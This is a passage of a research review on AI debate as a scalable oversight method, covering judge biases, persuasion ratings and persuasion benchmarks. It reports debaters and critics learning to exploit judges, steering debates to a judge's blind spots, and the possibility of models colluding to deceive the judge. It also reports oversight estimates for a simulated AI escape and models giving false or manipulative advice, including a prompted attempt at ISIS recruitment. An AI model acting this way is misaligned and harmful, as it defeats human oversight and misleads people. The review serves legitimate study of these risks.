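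The reward influenced the models' final behaviour much more than their instructions did. A solver instructed to give wrong answers still reached about the same peak accuracy as before, because training overrode the instruction. Training also overrode honest instructions. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but they ended up arguing against the solver just as critics told to attack did.

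### Why the judge held up in one experiment and not the other

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference from Wells and colleagues' results mainly to the task. Their Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and the stronger judge could already recognise most correct solutions, so better mathematics or criticism could add little. The DeepMind model was more capable and its problems were harder, so the critic could win more often by learning to find real mistakes. Wells and colleagues had also limited how much the debaters could write.

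The rules probably mattered as well. In preliminary runs without word limits, the DeepMind critic also learned to exploit the judge and soon won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Even without an answer key, a developer who expected many of the solutions to be correct could be suspicious of a critic that won almost every debate. A critic that misled the judge less often would be harder to detect.

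It is also unclear whether the critic needs training at all. In preliminary tests at DeepMind, critics that did not learn during training did no better than no critic, so the researchers concluded that the solver and critic must train together. But Wells and colleagues mention unpublished results suggesting that a fixed critic may outperform a trained one. Arcadia Alignment, using best-of-N as a substitute for training, found little benefit from optimising the critic. If a fixed critic is enough, developers could avoid teaching it to exploit the judge, although the solver might eventually learn to exploit the critic.

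These experiments used mathematics because researchers can check the answers. Debate would be more useful to developers on tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research. The DeepMind researchers expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones on those tasks.

In another 2026 experiment, *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with the prover–estimator protocol, in which one model breaks an argument into claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The models worked on long reading tasks with checkable answers. The protocol's mathematical guarantee assumes that both models play close to their best possible strategies and that training gives them accurate incentives. Guan and Hou designed the rewards to match the theory but found that its assumptions did not hold in practice, so the guarantee may not apply to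 models trained this way.

### The judge's systematic errors

A judge's errors matter more in training when they follow a pattern. Suppose a judge is wrong in 10% of debates at random. A debater can't learn to cause these errors, and the true side still earns more reward on average. Now suppose the judge is wrong whenever a certain kind of argument appears, which at first happens in 10% of debates. The judge's accuracy starts at the same 90%, but a debater that learns to use the argument whenever it has the false answer can win all of those debates, and the judge's accuracy on them falls to zero.

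Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) warn of this danger in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, the three argue that a judge must be reliable on every claim a dishonest debater could steer the debate towards, not only on average. A judge who is right about 99% of such claims may still side with a dishonest debater who can steer the debate to the other 1%.

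Human judges make systematic errors too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that 369 judges shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side whose arguments were written to exploit common biases, whether or not that side was right.

Voudouris and others suggest that a jury of different judges might reduce the risk. If three judges each make independent errors 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will still be wrong 10% of the time, and a debater that can fool one judge can fool all three.

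Carro and colleagues tested this with panels of AI judges who discussed their verdicts. On panels of three copies of the same model, outvoted judges gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. On more varied panels the pattern reversed, and outvoted judges gave up a correct answer 18.7% of the time and a wrong one 25.8% of the time. The varied panels differed in both their underlying models and their assigned personas, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The debaters also weren't trained against these panels, and a debater rewarded for persuading a varied panel might still find errors that its members share.

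## How much does a persuasion rating depend on the judge?

A persuasion rating measures how a debater does with a particular judge, and the same debater may do better or worse with another. Khan and colleagues found a sign of this when they tested two of their lower-rated debaters on people. Across three model judges, a best-of-4 version of Claude 2.1 had a rating of 79 and a best-of-16 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo had a rating of −60. The 139-point gap means Claude 2.1 should win 69% of contests between them.

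People then gave 519 verdicts on debates and consultancies by these two models. They were about equally accurate with both and found both about equally convincing as consultants, even though the models' ratings were very different. GPT-4-Turbo had been clearly more persuasive and had led to more accurate verdicts, although its rating of 141 was only 62 points above Claude 2.1's. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and models probably differ in what persuades them.

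This evidence is indirect, because nobody judged a contest between the two debaters. Judge accuracy in self-play depends on a debater's advantage when arguing for the true answer, so two debaters can produce equal accuracy even if one would usually beat the other. A direct test would have people judge the tournament matches.

### Three model judges, the same debates

GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo all judged the same 40 tournament matches. Their rankings of the 20 debaters were similar, with rank correlations of 0.97 between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 and 0.94 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The same three debaters always took the top three places, and the same four came last. In the middle of the table, some debaters moved by up to four places:

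| Debater | Rank with GPT-4-Turbo judging | With Claude 2.1 | With GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, best-of-16 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 and revised after criticism | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, revised after criticism only | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Khan and colleagues suggest that the Claude debaters dropped because GPT-4-Turbo had picked their best-of-N arguments. Those arguments suited GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, which the other two judges did not fully share.

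In one match, two judges read the same debates but favoured different debaters overall. GPT-4-Turbo chose the plain version of Claude 2.1 over the best-of-16 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo in 57.7% of its rulings, giving Claude a lead of 54 rating points. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the best-of-16 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo won 52.7% of the rulings and led by 19 points.

Judges also differ in how far apart they place the debaters. GPT-4-Turbo produced a wider range of ratings than the weaker judges, probably because it was better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. A judge who picked winners at random would give all the debaters about the same rating. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo gave the best-of-32 version of itself a 58.7% win rate over the version that used best-of-4 and revision, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave it only 50.7%. These win rates imply rating gaps of 61 and 5 points, respectively.

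### Longer arguments

Khan and colleagues measured the effect of length by asking Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. These six debaters competed on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and their ratings rose notably with length. Longer arguments may deserve to win more often because they can include more evidence, but the researchers found that model judges favoured them even when they were worse. People may share this bias, since Parrish and colleagues found that human judges also tended to choose the side that had written more.

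The usual correction for length is a word limit, but Khan and colleagues' range of 70 to 150 words lets one argument be twice as long as another. GPT-4-Turbo kept close to its target of 100 words, while the other models varied more, and debaters that revised their arguments tended to write more. Researchers could instead add the difference in length to the rating formula and compare debaters as if their arguments were equally long. This adjustment would also remove any advantage a debater earned by using the extra words for good evidence.

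### The position of the answers

Of the judges that Khan and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest bias towards answers in a particular position, and people had very little. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the answers swapped places while remaining more than 98% confident, so high confidence doesn't rule out this bias.

Averaging the verdicts from both positions keeps position from favoring either debater overall, but it makes the gap between the debaters look smaller. Suppose debater 1 is 200 points better than debater 2, and the first position is worth another 200 points. Debater 1 wins 91% of the time from the first position and 50% from the second. The average is 70%, which corresponds to a lead of about 150 points. Position bias may therefore be one reason ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo were closer together.

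### Who speaks last

A debater who speaks second in each round can answer what the opponent has just said and has the last word. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* compared debates in which the models took turns with debates in which both sides wrote at the same time. When the models took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the 290 debates in five of the six pairings.

Researchers can't correct for this by swapping the finished speeches, because the second speaker's replies would then come before the statements they answer. The debates had to run again with the other model opening. Even with this correction, the two formats gave different ratings:

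| Debater | Rating when taking turns | Rating when writing at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 107.6 | 110.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −53.8 | −88.3 |
| GPT-4o | −59.8 | −35.3 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash was 6 points ahead of GPT-4o in one format and 53 points behind in the other. Speaking order may not be the only reason for this difference, because the opening model in the turn-taking format also chose which side to defend. As a result, the models did not always argue each side equally often.

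### Do judges favour their own family?

According to Khan and colleagues, Zheng and others (2023) found that language models tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. Such a preference can't favour either side in self-play, since both debaters are the same model. In cross-play, it would raise the ratings of debaters related to the judge.

Khan and colleagues found no clear sign in their tournament that judges favour their own model family. Claude 2.1 ranked the best-of-N versions of itself lower than GPT-4-Turbo did. GPT-3.5-Turbo did favour its own model in the match described above, but 52.7% is close enough to 50% to be chance. However, the tournament was not a good test, because GPT-4-Turbo had selected the best-of-N arguments. If its preferences differed from those of the other judges, that could have hidden a mild preference for their own family.

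The safest correction is to use a judge unrelated to any debater, or to average over judges from several families. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, and one of the debaters, Claude Sonnet 4, is from the same family. Sonnet 4 finished well behind o3, so any favouritism did not put it first, but it may still have raised its rating. Averaging does not remove preferences that judges from different families may share, such as a preference for long arguments.

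### Model judges and people rating the same speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with people as judges of 631 opening speeches, which averaged about 600 words. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and various automatic systems produced the rest. For each speech, 15 people had rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. The models answered the same question.

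Some models agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly, but size did not fully determine agreement. OpenAI's o3 agreed with people less well than several weaker models did.

The strongest model judges ranked the speeches much as people did but gave them lower scores. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the expert debaters an average of about 4, close to the human average. It gave speeches written by GPT-2, a much older language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Because the difference grew as the speeches got worse, it would not fully cancel when the judge compared two sides in a contest, and the model judge would probably produce larger gaps between good and bad debaters than people would.

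How well a model seems to substitute for human judges also depends on how agreement is measured. Llama-3.1-8B matched people's scores more closely than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, because it used the scale more as people did, but the larger model was better at ranking the speeches. Ranking matters more for persuasion ratings, because judges in a contest only decide which side was better.

Sternlicht and colleagues then used the five best model judges to evaluate new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five scored them above those of the expert debaters. This result is less certain than the close agreement on rankings suggests. The researchers had checked the judges against people on speeches from before 2021, when GPT-2 was the most advanced language model used, so the check would not have revealed a preference for the style of modern AI writing. This possibility is worth taking seriously because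 Zhang and colleagues' automatic judge placed experienced debaters much lower than human judges did.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Carro and colleagues tested how debate affects judges with different prior beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, writing up to 100 words in each of three turns. About half the judges started with a true belief about the general topic and half with a false one. The judges chose one statement from the pair before the debate and again afterwards.

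The human experiments had 507 participants, divided among five conditions. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so earlier ones could not influence the verdict:

| What people judged | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
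| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it probably overstates the benefit, because this group happened to start well below the others and some of its members would have improved just by guessing again. Combining the three groups that judged a debate and answered the same question twice gives a steadier estimate. Based on their percentages, 157 of 324 people were right beforehand and 190 afterwards, a rise from 48% to 59%.

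Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. Accuracy was 9 percentage points higher with debate in the main comparison, but with 80 to 92 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 8 points.

After a debate, people who were more confident were more often right. Among people who judged alone or before talking to others, accuracy was 61% overall and 74% for those who were at least 75% confident. People who had been less confident before the debate also seemed to gain more, though this difference could easily be chance.

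Model judges gave mixed results on the same debates. These are the figures for models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

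Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when the judge is moderately less able than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to benefit from the debate, and Gemma too weak to evaluate their arguments. People don't fit this pattern neatly, because they benefited even though they presumably knew much less than the debaters.

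In other tests, the researchers instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief instead rose from 4% to 20%. These results may partly measure obedience, because the researchers told the models to answer from their assigned viewpoint but also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough.

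*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and others, 2025) had earlier studied judges' prior beliefs. As Carro and colleagues describe it, the judges had either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and climate change, and some were models with personas meant to mirror those views. Debate led to better judgements than consultancy. The models with personas were more accurate than both people and models without personas, whereas the models that Carro and colleagues instructed ended up about as accurate as people. Carro and colleagues think their instructions may have been better at overriding the models' prior knowledge.

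People gained more from debate in the newer experiment, but they also started out less accurate. The topics may have mattered too. Someone who has argued about climate change for years is probably harder to persuade than someone with a mistaken impression of supersonic aircraft.

### Several judges instead of one

When Khan and colleagues pooled verdicts from up to six people on each question, weighted by confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, taking the majority of several verdicts on the same debate raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. Neither method was designed to correct a bias that all the judges share, and majority voting can also create cycles in which debater A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

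In Carro and colleagues' experiment, group verdicts weighted by confidence were correct 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. The researchers calculated these verdicts from participants in the other conditions, so the result is not an independent replication. Discussion changed accuracy little, from 63.0% to 62.2% when people talked to one another and from 54.3% to 57.1% when they talked to two AI models.

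Discussion mostly led AI judges to conform. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and those in the majority 8%. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

Outvoted judges on these uniform panels readily gave up correct answers, which is also a sign that wrong positions could be more persuasive than right ones, especially as the judges with correct answers had been slightly more confident. Panels of seven showed the same pattern. Outvoted judges gave up 16.5% of correct answers and 8.6% of wrong ones on uniform panels, compared with 11.1% and 27.8% on varied panels.

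This is weak evidence against the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute. In the main comparison, which accounted for the judges' confidence, the difference on the uniform panels was not significant (p = 0.22). Carro and colleagues point out that a model told to hold a false belief may stick to it more firmly than one told to hold a true belief. The panel members were following these instructions, not trying to win a debate.

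### Separating truth from sincerity

The split ratings in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* measure the effect of sincerity, which is whether a debater believes the answer it defends, regardless of whether that answer is true. To find out what the models believed, the researchers asked each of them about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, five times each, and then reworded the questions. They kept the 145 on which all four models gave consistent answers.

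All four models were more persuasive when arguing for the side they believed, but the difference was much larger for some than for others. When the models took turns to speak, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 on the side it believed, but did much worse on the other side. Its lower overall rating therefore reflected difficulty in arguing for views it did not hold.

However, the judge's opinion could explain much of this. When the debaters wrote at the same time, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its rulings on average, whichever models were arguing. If it shared the debaters' views on most questions, a model arguing sincerely would usually be on the side the judge already favoured. The models would then have higher ratings for sincere arguments even if they argued equally well for both sides.

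A comparison of individual arguments gives some support to this explanation. GPT-5-chat compared arguments a model had written for its own position with arguments the same model had written against it. It preferred the insincere arguments, those against the model's own position, for clarity, relevance and use of evidence. The sincere arguments had won more debates, but they do not seem to have been better written. The comparison used a different judge and a different question from the debates, so we can't tell which difference changed the result.

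When the models could choose a side, they also switched to the judge's side much more often if the researchers described a judge who disagreed with them than if they received no description. A developer who lets debaters choose their answers may therefore learn what the debaters expect the judge to believe.

Sincerity matters for judge accuracy because a capable model usually believes the true answer. Suppose a model gains 200 rating points when it argues for what it believes, and no extra points when that answer is true. If the model's beliefs are right on 90% of questions, the judge will be right in 71% of its self-play debates, because the copy arguing for the true answer is usually the sincere one. On questions where the model's beliefs are right only 60% of the time, judge accuracy falls to 55%. If the model learns to argue equally well for things it doesn't believe, accuracy falls to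 50% on all questions.

Khan and colleagues rated debaters separately for true and false answers but did not record which answers the debaters believed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* split its ratings by belief, using questions that had no answer key. Separating the effects of truth and belief would require questions with known answers that the models often get wrong. Each debater would then need four ratings, one for each combination of true or false and believed or disbelieved. If true answers still had an advantage when the debater did not believe them, sincerity could not explain that advantage.

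### Estimating the judges' reliability

Instead of treating all judges alike, a rating model can estimate how much each judge's verdicts reveal. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework*, Xu and colleagues added one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that judge k prefers competitor 1 to competitor 2 = γₖ(s₁ − s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the competitors' scores, and γₖ is the judge's sensitivity to the difference between them. If two debaters are 200 rating points apart, a judge with a γ of 1 picks the higher-rated one 76% of the time, a judge with a γ of 0.5 does so 64% of the time, and a judge with a γ of 0 does so 50% of the time. Doubling every γ and halving every score would leave these predictions unchanged, so Xu and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the product of all the γ values to be 1.

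The model estimates scores and judges' sensitivities (γ) together, without an answer key. A judge gets a high γ if its verdicts closely follow the score differences implied by all the verdicts combined, and its verdicts then have more influence on the scores.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, using ten models as judges. Weighting the judges unequally gave a rank correlation with human preferences of 0.996, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which the researchers regard as a correction. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and the next two models scored 0.725 and 0.701, each with an uncertainty of about ±0.2, so the order of the top three is not reliable.

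A high γ means that a judge is consistent with the panel's overall verdict, not that the judge is right. If most of the judges prefer long arguments, the method may give the most weight to those who prefer length most strongly. The model also assumes that all judges rank the competitors in the same order and differ only in how clearly they distinguish them. The human check by Khan and colleagues suggests that people see a large difference between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 but almost none between Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model can't describe such people, because changing γ shrinks or stretches both gaps by the same proportion.

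### Rating the overseer against the overseen

Engels and colleagues, who gave judges ratings of their own, treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and the system it oversees. In debate, the judge is the overseer. If J is the judge's rating and D is the debaters' rating, the Elo formula becomes:

chance that oversight succeeds = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

D is high when debates by that model often lead judges to the false answer, so it is closer to the reverse of the correct-answer advantage than to a persuasion rating.

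The researchers then compared both ratings with the models' general ability. They expected each rating to stay flat while a model is too weak for the task, rise with ability, and level off once more ability no longer helps. On QuALITY, only the judges' ratings rose with ability, and the same pattern appeared on questions about common misconceptions and on logic puzzles. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, neither rating changed much with ability. Khan and colleagues had also found that a stronger judge was more accurate with debaters of every strength. Improving the judge may therefore matter more for accuracy than improving the debaters.

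Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how well a weak model could oversee a much stronger one through a series of steps, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 51% of the time. Adding a step makes the gap between models smaller but creates another chance of failure, so the researchers calculated the best number of steps for each task.

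With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% for finding malicious code, and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. Part of debate's lead comes from the task itself, because a judge guessing between two answers succeeds half the time in a single step. The success rates fell further for stronger systems. These estimates assume that the trends measured on 2025 models continue and that the debaters really oppose each other. Advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

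## Do persuasion benchmarks agree, and are more persuasive models more accurate?

In most tests of AI persuasion, a model talks to one listener, either a person or another model, without an opponent. Some tests ask about the listener's belief before and after the conversation, while others record an action, such as signing a petition or giving money. A model that ranks first on one test can rank last on another, even though people often read all these scores as measures of one ability, persuasiveness.

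### Winning contests, changing beliefs and prompting actions

A debater who loses can change the judge's belief more than one who wins. A debater who raises a judge's confidence in an answer from 20% to 45% has moved the judge by 25 percentage points but still loses, while one who raises it from 49% to 51% wins. Win rates are also relative, so if every debater improves by the same amount, their ratings stay the same. A measure of belief change would record the improvement.

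*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured belief change. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political, AI persuaders raised agreement by about 13 points and elite human debaters by about 8. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, had spent about eight hours researching the issues, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

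In Belluzzo and colleagues' opposed debates, Llama 3.1 405B was only about level with experienced debaters. The AI models in the later experiment were mostly newer, and nobody argued against them, so we can't tell which difference gave them the larger lead. Their effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later.

The same researchers then measured an action, donating to charity. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser. Those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average than a control group, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more.

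Changing beliefs and prompting actions may be different skills, so a score for belief change may be a poor guide to what a model can get people to do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated. Instructing the model to give information about the issue changed attitudes more than other instructions did, but did not have the same advantage in changing behaviour.

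### Nine rankings of the same fifteen models

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, tested whether automated benchmarks rank models in the same order. They ran nine published methods on fifteen models, ranging from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1-mini played the listener and GPT-4o the judge wherever a method needed one. The last column shows how closely each ranking followed the models' general ability:

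| Method | What the model has to do | What the score measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | Change in the listener's stated support | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one of two arguments | How often a judge prefers it to GPT-4's justification | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Change in stated intentions | 0.63 |
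| Rewrite Text | Make a person's text more persuasive | Rating by a model trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Trick the listener into saying a codeword | Share of games won | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Overcome resistance to a harmless request | A judge's rating of the attempt | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Talk the listener out of money, as a con artist | Dollars received | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | How often the listener gives that answer | −0.57 |
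| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a discussion with two other models | Change in the other models' answers | Not calculated |

The researchers compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Across all pairs of the eight most reliable methods, the average correlation was 0.25 and the highest was 0.73. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine methods. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

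Random variation explains little of this disagreement. Eight of the nine methods ranked the models similarly when the researchers used only half the test items, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation only to 0.29. The choice of models matters more, as the uncertainty interval for a different selection of models runs from 0 to 0.5.

Most of the agreement came from the weaker models, which nearly every method placed near the bottom. Among the five most capable models, the average correlation between methods was 0.00. Five models are too few for a precise figure, but regulators and developers worry most about these models. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and a low score on one test could falsely reassure them.

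Methods that measured the same kind of outcome agreed no better than methods that measured different kinds. The average correlation was 0.13 between methods that scored the same outcome (belief change, argument quality or behaviour) and 0.30 between methods that scored different ones. That difference could easily be chance.

The type of task seemed to matter more. The five methods that Dementaviciute and colleagues classed as rational persuasion correlated with one another at 0.56 on average. MakeMeSay, MakeMePay and False Claim, which all involve tricking or misleading the listener, correlated on average at only 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the other five. However, the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping just eight methods, and no grouping was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of groupings. Zaman and others (2026) found similar disagreement when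 they tested six models in six situations that invited manipulation, with an average correlation of 0.055.

None of the nine methods produces debate ratings like those of Khan and colleagues. Dementaviciute and colleagues left out tournaments because a model's result depends on which other models take part. The method closest to a debate, Mislead Debate, was also the only unreliable one. It became reliable when they removed a tight limit on message length, but the new ranking correlated at only 0.21 with the old one. A length limit can therefore determine which model appears most persuasive.

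### Able to persuade, or willing to?

A model can score low because it refuses the task. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every attempt at MakeMePay. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero. When they excluded refusals, the average correlation between methods rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

This correction misses models that decline indirectly. On False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Claude Fable 5.1 either refused or corrected the claim 84% of the time. Among paragraphs that supported the false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol's convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Counting only these paragraphs raised the method's average correlation with the others from −0.26 to 0.38.

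These corrected figures may overstate the skill of the models that decline most often. If a model supports only the more believable falsehoods, its success rate comes from easier cases. Even so, the original False Claim ranking clearly reflects models' willingness to mislead more than their skill at it.

Concessions distort debate ratings in the same way. Measuring willingness directly is one way to separate it from ability. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) scores whether a model tries to persuade people on harmful topics, regardless of whether it would succeed. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a user to join the terrorist group ISIS when prompted to.

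### Persuasiveness and general ability

Dementaviciute and colleagues measured general ability with difficult exam questions and an instruction-following test. Subjective Opinion's ranking of the models was closer to the ability ranking than to the ranking from any other persuasion method. When the researchers removed the part of each ranking that ability predicted, the average correlation between methods fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

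The correlations between some pairs of methods changed by more than the average. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01, so these two methods had agreed only because both favoured capable models. The correlation between False Claim and Reduce Meat rose from −0.11 to 0.39. More capable models had more often declined to write false paragraphs, which had hidden some of the agreement between these two methods.

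Some researchers use debates between models to test general ability, because stronger models tend to win. But debate ratings don't always follow ability, as GPT-4o's low rating in the school-mathematics debates showed. If a debate rating only reproduces a ranking by general ability, we learn nothing new about persuasion from it. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation between debate ratings and general ability, which would let readers check whether this is the case.

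With human listeners, persuasiveness is less closely linked to ability among advanced models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations about political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Among models the researchers fine-tuned in the same way, each tenfold increase in training compute raised the effect on people's agreement by 1.8 percentage points. Among models that developers fine-tuned in their own ways, there was no reliable trend. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in scale, differed in effect by 3.5 points, so a developer's fine-tuning can matter more than a tenfold increase in compute.

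### The simulated listener

Automated benchmarks replace the human listener with a model, and the instructions given to that model can change the scores enormously. Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou argue in *A Thousand Faces* (2026) that a realistic listener needs reasons for its views. Suppose two people find camping exhausting, one because their tent leaked and the other because they did all the shopping, driving and cooking. Offering a better tent might persuade the first person, but it gives the second no reason to go.

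Zhuang and colleagues wrote detailed backgrounds for 1,000 simulated people and counted an attempt as successful only if the listener explicitly agreed with no remaining conditions. With its best strategy, a DeepSeek model persuaded these listeners 37% of the time, while it succeeded 89% to 100% of the time on three earlier benchmarks. The benchmarks also differed in their topics and definitions of success, so the detailed backgrounds probably explain only part of the gap.

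Success rates also depended on the model playing the listener. DeepSeek succeeded 49% of the time when GPT-5 nano played the listeners and judged success, but 10% of the time when a Qwen model did both. The three persuasion strategies finished in the same order each time, which suggests that the order is more reliable than the percentages. But rankings can also change with the listener. Reduce Meat uses one listener who is easy to persuade and one who is hard to persuade, and Dementaviciute and colleagues found a correlation of −0.30 between the rankings from the two.

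### True and false advice in a paid quiz

None of these scores shows whether persuasion makes listeners' beliefs more accurate. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Durmus and others (2024) found each new generation of models more persuasive than the last. Liu and colleagues then tested how persuasion affects accuracy, using questions with known answers.

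The researchers gave 888 people a quiz with ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. The quiz takers knew the advice might not be helpful and were not allowed to search the web.

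| Persuader | Accuracy with true advice | Accuracy with false advice | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether its advice was true or false. Its true advice raised quiz takers' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points more than true advice from humans did, and its false advice lowered accuracy by 7.3 points more. Claude's greater persuasiveness did not make quiz takers more accurate overall. With equal amounts of true and false advice, they did slightly worse on average with Claude than with a person, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

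Claude's true advice was proportionally more effective than its false advice. People working alone got 29.8% of the questions wrong, and true advice removed about two-fifths of those errors. False advice removed only about a fifth of the correct answers, probably in part because people who know an answer are harder to mislead. But people working alone gave more than twice as many correct answers as wrong ones, so false advice still lowered accuracy slightly more than true advice raised it.

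We can use these figures to estimate how often a persuader must argue for the true answer to improve people's accuracy. If Claude gives true advice on a share p of the questions, accuracy is 55.1% plus 27.3 percentage points times p. This exceeds the 70.2% that people achieve alone when p is above about 55%. A more persuasive model may therefore help more if it usually argues for the true answer, but it does more harm if it usually argues for wrong ones.

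A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 gave a less favourable result. People were right 75.3% of the time alone, 83.6% with true advice and 57.8% with false advice. By the same calculation, DeepSeek would need to give true advice on more than about 68% of questions to improve people's accuracy overall. Some questions differed from those in the first experiment, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek was more harmful than Claude.

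Quiz takers seemed to become more suspicious as the quiz went on. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. Most of this decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had stayed at least 80% sure of the correct answer despite Claude's false advice, they followed its later advice less often.

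### When people don't find out that the advice was wrong

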